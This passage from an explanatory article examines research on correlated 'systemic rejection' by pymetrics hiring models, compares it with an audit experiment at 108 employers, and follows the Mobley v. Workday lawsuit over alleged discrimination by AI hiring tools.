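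The 4% figure comes from a small group. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. Those who applied ten times may also be unusual, because people who find a job tend to stop applying. The group could therefore contain more people whom employers keep rejecting, which would raise the rate even if the models were not similar.

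A simulation avoids this problem. Since a model always gives the same score to the same game results, the researchers could ask pymetrics how 1,000 randomly chosen applicants would have done at positions they never applied to. Pymetrics obtained results for 939 applicants on 495 models. The least successful applicant passed 52 models, or about 11%.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers roughly estimated which jobs each applicant might consider. They started with the models that had assessed the applicant and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those models. The resulting sets averaged 145 models per person. The researchers then drew different numbers of models at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications for the rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

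These 25 applications make systemic rejection rare on average, but the least successful applicant in the simulation would still have about a 6% chance of failing at all 25 positions if they were drawn at random from the 495 models. That applicant would need about 60 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%. Passing the screening also only means that a recruiter may look at the application, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

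The simulation shows that the models' decisions are correlated, but not that they are wrong. If some people are worse at most of these jobs, accurate models would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they could not tell an unsuitable applicant from a good one whom the games underrated.

The data also end in December 2022, four months after another company acquired pymetrics, and later models may behave differently. Tools that read CVs may also behave differently, although models from different vendors could still produce similar results if they were built on the same language model.

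### A comparison with 108 large employers

Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters to find out whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies and recorded which ones led to a call or message from the employer. Some of the companies may have used screening algorithms, but probably not all from one vendor.

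Independence predicts these results well:

| Applications per invented applicant | Number of applicants | Expected share with no response | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 65 | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Across all numbers of applications, the expected and actual shares differ by no more than chance would produce (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening.

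The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally attractive to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, which would make employers' decisions agree even if each employer used its own method. Without those differences, we should expect the decisions to be close to independent. The matching was also approximate, because the experiment generally did not send an identical CV to several employers. Bommasani and colleagues instead treated CVs as one person's if they shared a name and certain other details, such as race, sex and club memberships.

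The experiment is good evidence that the baseline formula works when decisions are independent, but it does little to show that a shared vendor caused the links between decisions in the pymetrics data. A better test would follow the same real people as they apply to some employers that share a vendor and others that don't.

### Mobley v. Workday

A pending lawsuit concerns whether a vendor can be liable when its tools affect applicants at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that companies using Workday's tools rejected all of his more than 100 applications, some within hours. Three more named applicants have joined, and the case now includes claims of discrimination by race, sex,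 age and disability. No court has decided whether any of these allegations is true.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the complaint also alleges that Workday's software incorporates pymetrics assessments and that its algorithms learn only from an employer's current workers. Workday replied at a hearing that the component only connects employers to other companies' tools, but it introduced no evidence. The pymetrics study can't settle the dispute because its results don't show which applications went through Workday.

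Workday denies wrongdoing. It argues that its tools assess qualifications, that customers choose whether to switch them on, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

In July 2024, the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as an agent of its customers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. The judge also dismissed claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those based on disparate impact. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that under the court's reasoning, a spreadsheet's maker is not responsible if an employer uses it to remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding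 whom to hire. The applicants allege that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some people and rejecting others.

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. At that stage, the applicants needed only plausible allegations. Workday had objected that the effects of its tools could differ between employers. The court answered that such differences don't prevent a group claim if statistics can prove the overall effect of a single policy. But the pymetrics results show that a total across employers can hide a disparity in particular jobs or suggest one that no job has.

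On 6 March 2026, the judge confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The judge dismissed the claims under California law and one applicant's disability claim, but allowed the applicants to amend them. On 22 June, the judge let the amended claims proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The California claims survived because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The judge dismissed a new claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant because the applicants had not obtained permission to add it. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, as Law360's *Mobley v.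 Workday, Inc* reports. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

The decisions about evidence could matter just as much. On 29 May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. The court refused again after a further review in July, because Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely opening the customer accounts that hold the data.

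Without such data, the applicants' own experiences prove little. Citing a Workday witness, they say that employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. But applicants and jobs differ a lot, so a long run of rejections is far more likely for some people than for others, even without discrimination. Comparing rejection rates by age, race, sex and disability for each job would be much more informative.

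On 14 September 2026, the applicants asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of them, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

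Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because these applicants are suing over being rejected and their experiences would look similar whether or not the features made rejection more likely. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.
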